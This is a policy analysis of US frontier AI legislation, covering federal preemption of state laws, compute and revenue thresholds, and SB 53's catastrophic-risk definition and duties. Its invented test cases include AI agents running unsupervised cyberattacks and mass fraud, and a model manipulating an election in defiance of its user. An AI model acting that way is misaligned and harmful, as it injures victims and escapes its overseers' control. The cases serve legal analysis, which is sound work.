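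The preemption clause's effect on SB 53 was uncertain. SB 53 requires developers to have a framework for managing risk, which concerns development, and to publish a report when they release a model, which could be described as a rule about deployment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause "could" preempt all three state frontier laws.

The July bill instead lists subjects on which states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and the reporting of safety incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. Illinois's law was less than three weeks old when Obernolte introduced the bill.

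| Feature | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | those specifically regulating the development of any AI model | those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
| A state rule on testing models for bias before release | displaced | probably allowed |
| Duration | three years, unless renewed | permanent |
| Role left to state attorneys general | can receive reports and sue under the federal act | the same |

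The federal bill would therefore use "catastrophic risk" to define both what developers must assess and much of what states may not regulate. A state could probably still require a company to disclose that its model might injure 40 people, because a risk of that size is not catastrophic under the definition. Anyone who wants to protect state authority therefore has a reason to favor a narrow definition, even if they would like the federal duties to be broad.

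The clause on incident reporting is wider than the others. It covers safety or security incidents involving any "AI model", but the bill requires reports only from developers of frontier models. If a smaller company's model caused a serious incident, federal law would not require the company to report it, and a state might be unable to require a report either. The exceptions for general laws, rules on how AI is used and the protection of minors would fill some of this gap. The drafters could close the rest by limiting the clause to frontier models.

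The word "new" may also cause disputes. California could argue that its obligations are not new because they date from 2025, and that the bill only prevents states from adding to them. Trahan's summary shows that the sponsors intend otherwise, but a summary is not part of the statute. If Congress wants to displace the three laws, it should name them in the text.

### Is the preemption worth it?

Obernolte's case for the bill combines the 2023 language of catastrophic risk with the 2025 language of competitiveness. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he promises that it will "protect Americans from catastrophic risk", give developers clear rules and keep the United States the global leader in AI. The June draft separated the two more clearly, defining developers' duties by catastrophic risk but justifying overriding the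 states by "national economic significance and international competitiveness". Both texts cite competitiveness as a reason to change who makes the rules, and both keep the idea of catastrophic risk.

The sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, but this argument is weaker now that copying has given three laws the same definition and thresholds. Complying with all three is a small burden for companies with over $500 million in revenue, and Cooley considers a single compliance program for California and New York feasible. Both states also let developers meet the incident-reporting rules by following federal standards that the state has accepted as equivalent or stricter. A federal agency could therefore reduce duplicate reporting without Congress preempting state laws.

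Differences between state laws have not been much of a problem so far. Illinois, the last state to act, improved on the earlier laws by requiring audits of developers' work. The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction, because New York's new office can also add requirements and any legislature can rewrite its definition. A company that trains one model for the whole country would then have to follow the strictest rule on each point.

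The better argument for a federal law is that it could do what the states have not. SB 53 relies on developers to assess themselves, and no state can act for the whole country against an imminent danger. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers, and the July bill moved toward both. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, had been concerned about the June draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date", citing its auditing rules and narrower preemption.

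That praise leaves out the removal of the three-year limit. Under the June draft, states would have regained their powers around 2029 if the federal system had failed. The July bill displaces fewer laws, but it does so permanently. It also lets the Commerce Department raise, but not lower, the computing and financial thresholds that determine which developers are covered. If smaller models became dangerous, as Newsom warned in 2024, the department could not extend the rules to them, and states could not require their developers to report incidents. Restoring the time limit would solve much of this problem, because Congress would have to review the results before renewing the preemption.

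State attorneys general could still sue under the federal act, which matters if a future administration has little interest in enforcing it. But they would be enforcing Congress's rules, and the states could no longer experiment with their own. Nearly everything in the federal bill comes from a state experiment, except the benefit test, the licensed inspectors and the emergency orders.

### Where the bills stand

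Congress has not passed either text. The June draft remains a discussion draft, and its frontier rules are now in a separate bill, H.R. 9925. That bill is competing with many others for Congress's time. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported in September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. Narrower proposals have moved slowly, too. A bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make them passed the Senate in January 2026, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it at that stage in August.

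Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the start of that month. New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), so companies are preparing to comply with the states' definitions whatever Congress does with them.

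## Computing and revenue thresholds that define a frontier model

The models that count as "most advanced" change as new ones are released. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database from a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines "frontier" models as those that were among the top ten by training compute when they came out, so the threshold rises as models grow. A law with this kind of definition would be hard to follow, because a company would have to compare its model with competitors' models, whose size is usually secret, to know whether it qualified. Drafters instead wrote fixed numbers into the law that suited the frontier of late 2023.

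Biden's order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which no publicly known model had reached. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about a fifth of that, 2.1 × 10^25. The American threshold therefore applied to the next generation of models, which Anderljung and colleagues had wanted regulators to treat as potentially dangerous. The EU's negotiators settled on a lower threshold of 10^25, which GPT-4 had already passed. CSIS traces the high thresholds in later American bills to Biden's order.

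The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. California, New York and Illinois did not copy it.

### How to calculate training compute

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, so the total is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. About two of the six operations (a multiplication and an addition) go to producing the model's prediction, and about four to working out how to adjust the parameter.

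Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B has 340 billion parameters, and Nvidia trained it on 9 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.4 × 10^11) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^25

This is above the European line and far below the American one. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would be just above the American line:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26

With 16 trillion tokens, the same model would come to 9.6 × 10^25, and California's law would not treat it as a frontier model.

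The compute formula counts only the parameters used to process each token. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the European threshold. Someone who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that V3 was well above the threshold.

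A law also has to specify which computing counts toward the threshold. The text of SB 53 in AGORA includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at a task) or other material modification. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model passes the threshold during the second stage.

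A small firm that fine-tunes someone else's openly released model probably has no duties under SB 53, even if the model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. The result is arguably a frontier model, because the original training run counts. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power on the model, and the firm has used only a little.

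Under a separate EU rule for adapted models, a company that modifies a general-purpose model can itself become a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. For Nemotron, that would be about 6 × 10^24 operations. Recital 111 of the AI Act also counts the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data. SB 53 does not mention this computing. The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025 include an annex on calculating training compute.

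### Cost, revenue and spending

American drafters added financial conditions, mostly to spare smaller companies.

| Text | Training compute | Financial condition |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | more than 10^26 (10^23 for mainly biological data) | none |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | more than 10^25, as a presumption the provider can rebut | none |
| SB 1047, final text, 2024 | more than 10^26 | training cost over $100 million |
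| First RAISE Act, 2025 | more than 10^26, or distilled from such a model | training cost over $100 million, or over $5 million for a distilled model |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | more than 10^26 | over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties only |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 bill | more than 10^26 | over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending for "large" developers; $5 billion and $10 billion for "very large" ones |

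The European Commission also uses a lower threshold, treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Only the higher threshold of 10^25 operations triggers the rules on systemic risk.

As computing gets cheaper, a condition based on training cost lets developers use more of it before the law covers their model. Suppose that renting a chip costs $2 an hour and the chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations then costs about $139 million, and SB 1047 would have covered the model. If the price fell to $1, the same run would cost about $69 million and the model would be exempt, though just as capable. The first RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have worked the same way. It counted only the cost of the final training run,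 at average market prices for cloud computing, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training".

Revenue avoids this problem but is a poor guide to what a company can build. A laboratory that raised $3 billion from investors but had no revenue could train one of the world's most capable models and still have only the lighter duties in California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the federal draft of June 2026 added a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers. That made the draft weaker still, because a laboratory without revenue would have fallen outside the category.

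The July bill dropped revenue from the basic definition, so any company that crosses 10^26 operations has some duties. For the "large" category, the U.S. House text requires both revenue and spending over the previous three years. The $3 billion laboratory would therefore remain exempt from the heavier duties until its revenue reached $50 million. Requiring only one of the two would close this gap, if the drafters kept the spending threshold high enough to exclude ordinary start-ups.

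### How many models and companies exceed each line

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 operations to train. They came from 12 developers, including Huawei, ByteDance, the French company Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached that level. Of the 33, only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch labels speculative) were estimated to be above 10^26.

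These counts were out of date within months, so projections give a better idea of current numbers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated trends in investment, hardware and the number of models released. Its central scenario has about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and 235 by 2030. For the European threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

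The same work by Epoch shows how a fixed compute threshold diverges from a definition based on the largest models of the day. It assumes that the compute of the largest training run grows by a factor of about 4.6 a year, so a fixed threshold falls behind that run by another factor of ten every year and a half. In the central scenario, 235 models would be above 10^26 in 2030 and count as frontier models in law, but only about 11 of them would have more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

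Whether this matters depends on the duties and the revenue condition. The law firm Orrick warned in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that developers the law does not cover today may be covered later. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a release from the Office of Representative Obernolte that the bill covers only a "handful of companies". That is plausible for the upper categories, but the lowest one has no financial condition and would grow with the number of large models.

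New York should soon have an official count of large developers, because its amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a state office to publish a list of those that have filed statements with it.

### Cheaper training, distillation and computing at the time of use

Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute. DeepSeek's V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than ten times as many as V3. The EU's presumption applies to GPT-4o but not to V3. Hacker and colleagues conclude that gains in efficiency and reinforcement learning undermined the threshold before officials properly applied it. They add that the threshold may miss small systems embedded in critical infrastructure and include large models that few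 people use.

The criticism about small embedded systems applies mainly to the EU, whose definition of systemic risk includes effects on the market and on rights. It has less force against SB 53, which concerns weapons, autonomous crimes and loss of control. For those dangers, efficient training is the bigger problem, because a model trained with less computing can be just as able to help make a pathogen. The first draft of SB 1047 addressed this by also covering models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Wiener later removed that clause, which would have kept efficient models within the law but required developers to predict test results before training.

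Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", is a cheaper way to get similar abilities. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, far below every frontier threshold, even if the student has most of the teacher's skill. The first version of the RAISE Act covered a student model if its teacher was a frontier model and its own training cost more than $5 million. At the chip prices assumed above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the 30-billion-parameter student would have been exempt, but one that took three times as much computing to train would not.

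New York dropped the distillation clause when it adopted California's definition. As a result, a company can release a distilled version of a frontier model without the report that the original required. If a different company makes the distilled version and trains nothing larger, it has no duties as a frontier developer. The clause would have been hard to apply, however, because it required the distilled model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the original, which invites a dispute whenever the distilled model is slightly worse. A company that had secretly used a competitor's outputs would also have had good reason not to admit it.

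The third difficulty is computing done after training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better with more computing for those steps, but this computing does not count as training. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations that spends an hour on a problem may outperform one trained with 2 × 10^26 that answers at once, yet only the second is a frontier model. SB 53 does count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason this way, which answers part of the objection, but it does not count the extra computing used when a user or a later developer pays for the model to reason longer.

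### Known before training and checked from outside

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms and still prefer them because a developer knows before training whether a model will cross the threshold, but learns what the model can do only afterwards. Developers have this advance knowledge because they must reserve chips and plan training runs months ahead. A law that waited for test results could not require anyone to secure a dangerous model during training. The EU uses developers' advance knowledge by requiring providers to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the threshold or when they expect it to, PPC Land reports.

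SB 53 requires officials who review its definitions for future revisions to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute meets the first two criteria very well, while a test of dangerous capabilities would meet them poorly. Revenue is easy to verify but doesn't measure anything about the model.

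Training compute is harder for outsiders to verify than defenders of compute thresholds suggest. Epoch considers only nine of its 33 compute estimates precise, because many developers do not publish the number of parameters or tokens. For some of the others, it inferred compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. The method does not work for reasoning models, because their scores also reflect the computing they use when they answer. An official who can demand a developer's records and data center bills could check the total fairly accurately, but a journalist or a rival usually could not.

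Compute is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but it is a poor measure of danger. The EU's law reflects this better than the American state laws do. Its threshold creates only a rebuttable presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below it. The state laws have neither provision. They exclude a biology model trained with 10^24 operations regardless of what it can design, and they cover a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations even if tests show it is harmless.

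### Who can change the numbers

SB 1047 would have let a state agency redefine the covered models by regulation from 2027. An early version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) records that the Legislature replaced it with annual recommendations. The California Department of Technology took public comments until June 2026 and must send the first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but the Legislature can ignore them. New York's office may recommend changes in its annual reports from 2028. Illinois's emergency management agency may do so from 2029, according to the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

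The European Commission can change the EU's thresholds without a new law. Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, directs it to amend them by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of what might require an amendment. A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported that reviewing the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* found that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

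The computing threshold should rise over time if "frontier" refers to how advanced a model is compared with others, and fall if it refers to how dangerous the model is. SB 53 directs the California Department of Technology to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This wording fits the first meaning, so it implies a rising threshold.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years and set them where they best separate developers whose activities present catastrophic risk from those whose activities do not. It would have to consider advances in algorithms, which are the main reason a smaller model might become dangerous. But the department could only raise the thresholds, even if these criteria called for lowering them.

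## Testing the definition of catastrophic risk on cases and against other definitions

SB 53 covers models above a computing threshold, and its definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers the largest developers have to look for in those models. A danger must meet every element of the definition, so a small change in the facts can change whether it counts.

### The elements

The text of SB 53 in AGORA defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to a harm of a certain size. Because the definition includes storage, a model that its developer never releases can pose a catastrophic risk if thieves could copy it and use it in an attack.

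Neither "foreseeable" nor "material" sets a minimum probability. One model might have a 1-in-10 chance of helping to injure 60 people, an expected 6 casualties. Another might have a 1-in-100,000 chance of helping to kill 5 million, an expected 50 deaths. The first risk is plainly material. A developer could dismiss the second as too unlikely, although its expected toll is about eight times as high. Courts should weigh size and probability together. Otherwise, developers could most easily leave out the largest disasters, which are usually the least likely.

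A model can contribute materially to a harm without being its main cause. The contribution is surely material if a terrorist group with its own laboratory needs the model for the one step it cannot solve itself, but it is not material if the model only tidies the group's notes. The statute contains no test for the cases in between, such as a model that shortens a six-month project to five months.

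Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same threshold, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough to meet it. Property damage has a separate threshold, so an attack that killed 45 people and did $900 million in damage would meet neither. Property can be "tangible or intangible", which probably includes data as well as machinery.

The harm must also arise from a single incident involving one of three kinds of conduct: expert-level help with weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or crime (murder, assault, extortion or theft), or escape from control. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asks whether the definition would apply to human error or a design flaw. In most cases it probably would not. If a model running a chemical plant misread a sensor and opened the wrong valve, killing 80 people, it would not have helped anyone make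 a weapon, attacked a computer system or escaped control. A human operator who made the same mistake might be guilty of negligence, but not of murder. The accident would therefore fall outside the definition, although the legislature's findings mention catastrophic risks from "malfunctions" as well as malicious uses.

Three exclusions remove some risks that would otherwise qualify. The exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot cite a competitor's chatbot as that source.

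Luskin rightly objects to the exclusion for the federal government's lawful activity, because lawful activity can still be dangerous. Her example is the atomic bomb testing in Nevada, which was legal and killed or injured many people. The exclusion lets a developer leave an agency's lawful use of its model out of its risk assessments, however dangerous that use is. Lawmakers may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the federal government, but a duty to assess a danger would not stop an agency from doing anything, and under a separate clause, the act already does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

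The definition excludes harm caused by a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Because the definition already requires a material contribution, this exclusion reassures developers but barely changes what the definition covers.

### Four invented cases

**A chatbot that helps with a pathogen.** Testers get past a new chatbot's refusals and find that it can guide a biology student through growing and releasing a virus that would probably kill several hundred people. This is a catastrophic risk under the clause on expert-level help. The developer's best defense is the exclusion for public information, on the grounds that every step appears in some published paper. That argument would probably fail, as it would have under the similar exclusion in SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in September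 2025 that a search engine might direct someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, whereas a frontier model can synthesize that information and guide the user through making one. But if a published handbook contained the whole protocol, the exclusion would probably apply, even if far more people used the chatbot than the handbook.

The infections might spread for months, but they would all arise from one release. The single-incident rule restricts what causes the harm and sets no limit on how long it lasts.

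**An unsupervised cyberattack.** A company leaves an AI agent to run on its own, and the agent breaks into a manufacturer's network and shuts it down, at a total cost of $1.2 billion. The risk of such an attack qualifies as catastrophic if the whole amount is property damage. But if $500 million is ruined machinery, $300 million is destroyed data and $400 million is sales lost while the factories stood idle, the developer can argue that the lost sales are not "damage to, or loss of, property". The remaining $800 million would be below the threshold.

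The developer would have had a weaker argument under the July 2025 draft, because it counted damage to "rights in money or property", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that month. The state could reply that the final law expressly excludes only one kind of financial loss, a fall in the value of shares, and requires courts to construe it liberally. A court could reasonably rule for either side.

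The attack also has to lack "meaningful" human oversight. *More on SB 53*, a blog post by a critic of the bill, lists this phrase among the bill's vague standards. An attack would be outside the definition if a criminal approved each target, but it is less clear whether it would be if the criminal only glanced at the agent's log once a day. The sensible test is whether the person understood what the agent was doing and could have changed it.

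**Many small frauds.** An agent working without supervision persuades 400,000 people to put $5,000 each into a fake investment, for a total loss of $2 billion. The conduct is theft by false pretense, which the statute lists, and the loss is twice the threshold. The result therefore depends on whether the thefts count as a "single incident". The state could argue that one agent carrying out one plan is one incident. But the July draft covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the legislature deleted "scheme, or course of conduct". A court would probably infer that lawmakers meant to exclude harm that accumulates over many separate thefts.

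If the agent instead emptied the same 400,000 accounts overnight through a single flaw in one bank's software, the loss would probably meet the definition. The victims would be no worse off than in the first version, so the distinction is hard to justify.

**Election manipulation.** A model writes millions of personalized false messages that keep enough people from voting to change the result of an election. Nobody dies and no property is damaged, so this is not a catastrophic risk. If anger over the result led to riots that killed 60 people, the harm would be large enough, but the case would still not qualify because manipulating voters is not one of the three listed kinds of conduct. If the model ran the campaign in defiance of its user, that might count as evading control, and the riot deaths could then make it a catastrophic risk. The law firm Goodwin (2025) similarly reads the act as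 addressing catastrophic risk rather than "more immediate risks" such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

### The same cases under the EU's "systemic risk"

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk depends on advanced capabilities, effects on the Union market and the risk's potential to spread. It sets no threshold for casualties or damage and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

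A provider that follows the EU's Code of Practice must always assess the pathogen and the cyberattack, since the Code names both kinds of risk. The Code would still cover the cyberattack if a criminal gang directed it, but SB 53 probably would not. The Code also covers the election case, under its category of harmful manipulation.

The frauds are harder to classify. Deceiving 400,000 people with personalized messages fits the Code's description of harmful manipulation fairly well. If a provider treated this as ordinary fraud, the provider would have to consider whether the risk was specific to the most advanced models. The small size of each theft would not matter much. Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that one feature the Code uses to select systemic risks is harm that is "compounding or cascading". SB 53's rule is nearly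 the opposite, because it counts only harm from a single incident.

| Case | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? | Deciding element | Systemic risk in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot helps with a pathogen | yes | expert-level help that is not already public | yes, the Code names it |
| Unsupervised cyberattack, $1.2 billion | yes, if enough of the loss is property damage | size of the property damage | yes, the Code names it |
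| Small frauds, $2 billion in total | probably not | single incident | probably, as manipulation |
| Election manipulation, no deaths | no | no qualifying harm or conduct | yes, the Code names it |

The European definition is wider in these four cases but narrower in some others. If an older and weaker model could have run the same frauds equally well, a European provider could conclude that the risk was not specific to advanced capabilities. SB 53 has no such condition for theft. If every victim of the cyberattack were in the United States, the effect on the Union market might be slight, whereas SB 53 covers harm to people and property anywhere.

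The two definitions also fail in different ways. Under California's definition, a developer can be certain that a danger falls outside the law even though the public would regard it as a disaster. The European definition could include nearly any large harm, but providers have to decide for themselves what "significant" means.

### Other definitions of catastrophe

Scholars of global catastrophe use much larger numbers. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the Future of Humanity Institute's website for a 2008 book of essays edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, counts an event that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, as a global catastrophe, but not one that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake. It leaves the exact cutoff between them open. Chin's definition is close to the upper figure. It covers widespread harm,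 such as "several million fatalities", or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

The federal Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which concerns national emergency planning, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to harm or set back human civilization worldwide. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, but an attack that injured 51 people would clearly not meet it.

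Chinese disaster planning may be closer to California's law. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They liken this definition to both SB 53 and China's top disaster tier, but do not give the Chinese figures. They also describe a catastrophe as persistently affecting many people over a wide area, which SB 53 does not require. A nerve agent that killed 60 people in one theater would meet SB 53's threshold even if it affected no one outside the building.

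| Definition | People | Damage | Must the harm be widespread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | no |
| Zhang and colleagues | at least dozens of casualties | billions of dollars | yes |
| Future of Humanity Institute | more than 10,000 deaths; 10 million is enough | more than $10 billion; $10 trillion is enough | yes, global |
| Chin | such as several million deaths | no figure | yes |
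| US act of 2022 | no figure | no figure | yes, global |

Relative to the Future of Humanity Institute's figures, SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for harm to people than for harm to property. Its casualty threshold is 1/200 of the number of deaths that the institute considered too few to qualify, while its damage threshold is a tenth of the matching amount. Both of the institute's reference points work out to $1 million in damage per death, compared with $20 million per casualty in SB 53. At the institute's ratio, a damage threshold of $1 billion would correspond to 1,000 deaths. The gap is partly because SB 53 also counts serious injuries.

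The definitions have different purposes. Scholars chose their numbers to mark out a field of study that ranges from asteroids to nuclear war. Emergency planners and legislators need numbers that determine when somebody must act, and officials have to act long before millions of people have died.

### Does a threshold of 50 people dilute the word?

People who care most about human extinction have reason to object that SB 53 uses the word "catastrophic" for fairly small events. A bad train crash can kill more than 50 people. If a company reports that its model poses a catastrophic risk, readers cannot tell from the label whether the danger is to 60 people or 60 million. After enough reports about smaller dangers, they may stop paying attention to reports about larger ones.

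Industry representatives have complained that the definition is too broad, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Luskin, writing about employees who want to report a danger, instead calls the threshold "too high a standard to meet". Someone who discovers that a model could help to poison 30 people cannot rely on the act's protection for reporting catastrophic risks. Luskin points out that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law, protects whistleblowers without a monetary threshold. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the definition "relatively broad" but notes that it covers only certain kinds of risk above a high threshold.

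The rule against false statements provides the best reply to the charge of dilution. If the threshold were 10 million deaths, a company could truthfully announce that its model posed no catastrophic risk even if the model could help someone kill 9 million people. With a threshold of 50 deaths, the same announcement rules out far more. A low threshold makes warnings less informative but reassurances more informative, and companies have much stronger reasons to reassure the public than to warn it.

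A developer also cannot predict a death toll with much precision. Tests may show that a model helps an amateur make a pathogen, but whether releasing the pathogen kills 60 people or 60,000 depends on the strain, the place and how doctors respond. A high threshold would encourage companies to argue about those estimates. By listing specific kinds of conduct, the definition already excludes train crashes and most other ordinary accidents.

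Dilution therefore significantly hinders public understanding but is a small defect in the law. The legislature could reduce it without changing the threshold by requiring developers to state roughly how large each harm could be. SB 53 already lets developers use "multiple-tiered thresholds" in their frameworks, so a company could separate dangers to dozens of people from dangers to millions, but the law does not require this.

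### Slow and cumulative harms

The opposite criticism is that the definition misses gradual disasters. Chin examines six catastrophic risks from AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. SB 53's list corresponds closely to the first three. Chin chose those three because leading laboratories already base their tests on them, and included the others partly because people increasingly regard them as credible threats.

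The single-incident rule could exclude gradual loss of control. Governments, banks and armies might hand over one decision after another to AI systems until nobody could take the decisions back. The result could be worse than any cyberattack, but it would not come from a single incident. The models would not necessarily have evaded anyone's control either, since people would have agreed to each step. Chin also points to second-order effects, such as political instability after mass unemployment. SB 53 would not cover these effects, even if thousands of people died, unless one of the listed kinds of conduct had caused the deaths in a single incident.

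Defenders of the definition can answer that SB 53 makes each developer assess its own models, which does not suit a danger that hundreds of companies contribute to. No test of one chatbot would show whether a society had become too dependent on AI. Such a danger calls for public monitoring, or for rules on what banks and armies may delegate to AI. The single-incident rule also gives courts something definite to examine. These are good reasons to leave gradual loss of control to other laws, but only if legislatures pass those laws.

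The same answer fails for the fraud case, because one agent from one company causes a loss that investigators can count. It also fails for the chemical plant accident, because a developer can test how often its model misreads a sensor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the July draft's high threshold by saying it captured "only the most dire situations". A $2 billion fraud is as dire as a $2 billion cyberattack, and the July wording would have treated them alike.

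Restoring the words "scheme, or course of conduct" would make the definition cover the frauds again, and adding serious malfunctions to the listed conduct would cover the accident. Election manipulation would need a larger change, because neither casualties nor dollars measure what voters lose when someone deceives them on that scale. To include it, a legislature would have to accept a less exact test, as the EU did.

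## What legal duties depend on the terms

SB 53's duties cover what a company must write down, publish, report and follow, and its defined terms determine who has each duty. The law does not forbid a developer from creating a catastrophic risk or limit how large that risk may be.

SB 53 imposes a few light duties on any developer of a "frontier model" and heavier ones on a "large frontier developer", which has more than $500 million in revenue. "Catastrophic risk" determines which dangers the large developers must assess, and "critical safety incident" determines which events all frontier developers must report. If the legislature deleted "catastrophic risk" from the act, companies would still have to publish a new model's release date, but they would no longer have to look for dangers in it. The term also determines which local rules the act overrides, namely city and county rules adopted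 since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### What SB 53 requires

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The copy of the act in AGORA lists ten matters the framework must cover. They include the company's thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the danger that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

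Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer below the revenue threshold can publish a single page with the release date, a way to contact the company, and the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

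A model can be dangerous before its release, for instance while it writes code for its developer. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law, but the office must give the Legislature and the governor anonymized totals every year, starting in January 2027.

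The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to every frontier developer. Large developers must not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks.

A large developer can be penalized up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow its own framework. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers. A laboratory with no revenue is legally required to report incidents and to be truthful about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general cannot seek the act's civil penalty if it does neither.

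### Protection for employees

SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer of any size may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act's transparency rules. The protection for reporting violations has no casualty threshold, so it covers an engineer who reports that the company skipped a test it had promised in its framework, even if the model could not hurt anyone.

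An employee who suffers retaliation for a report can sue. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues and award attorney's fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

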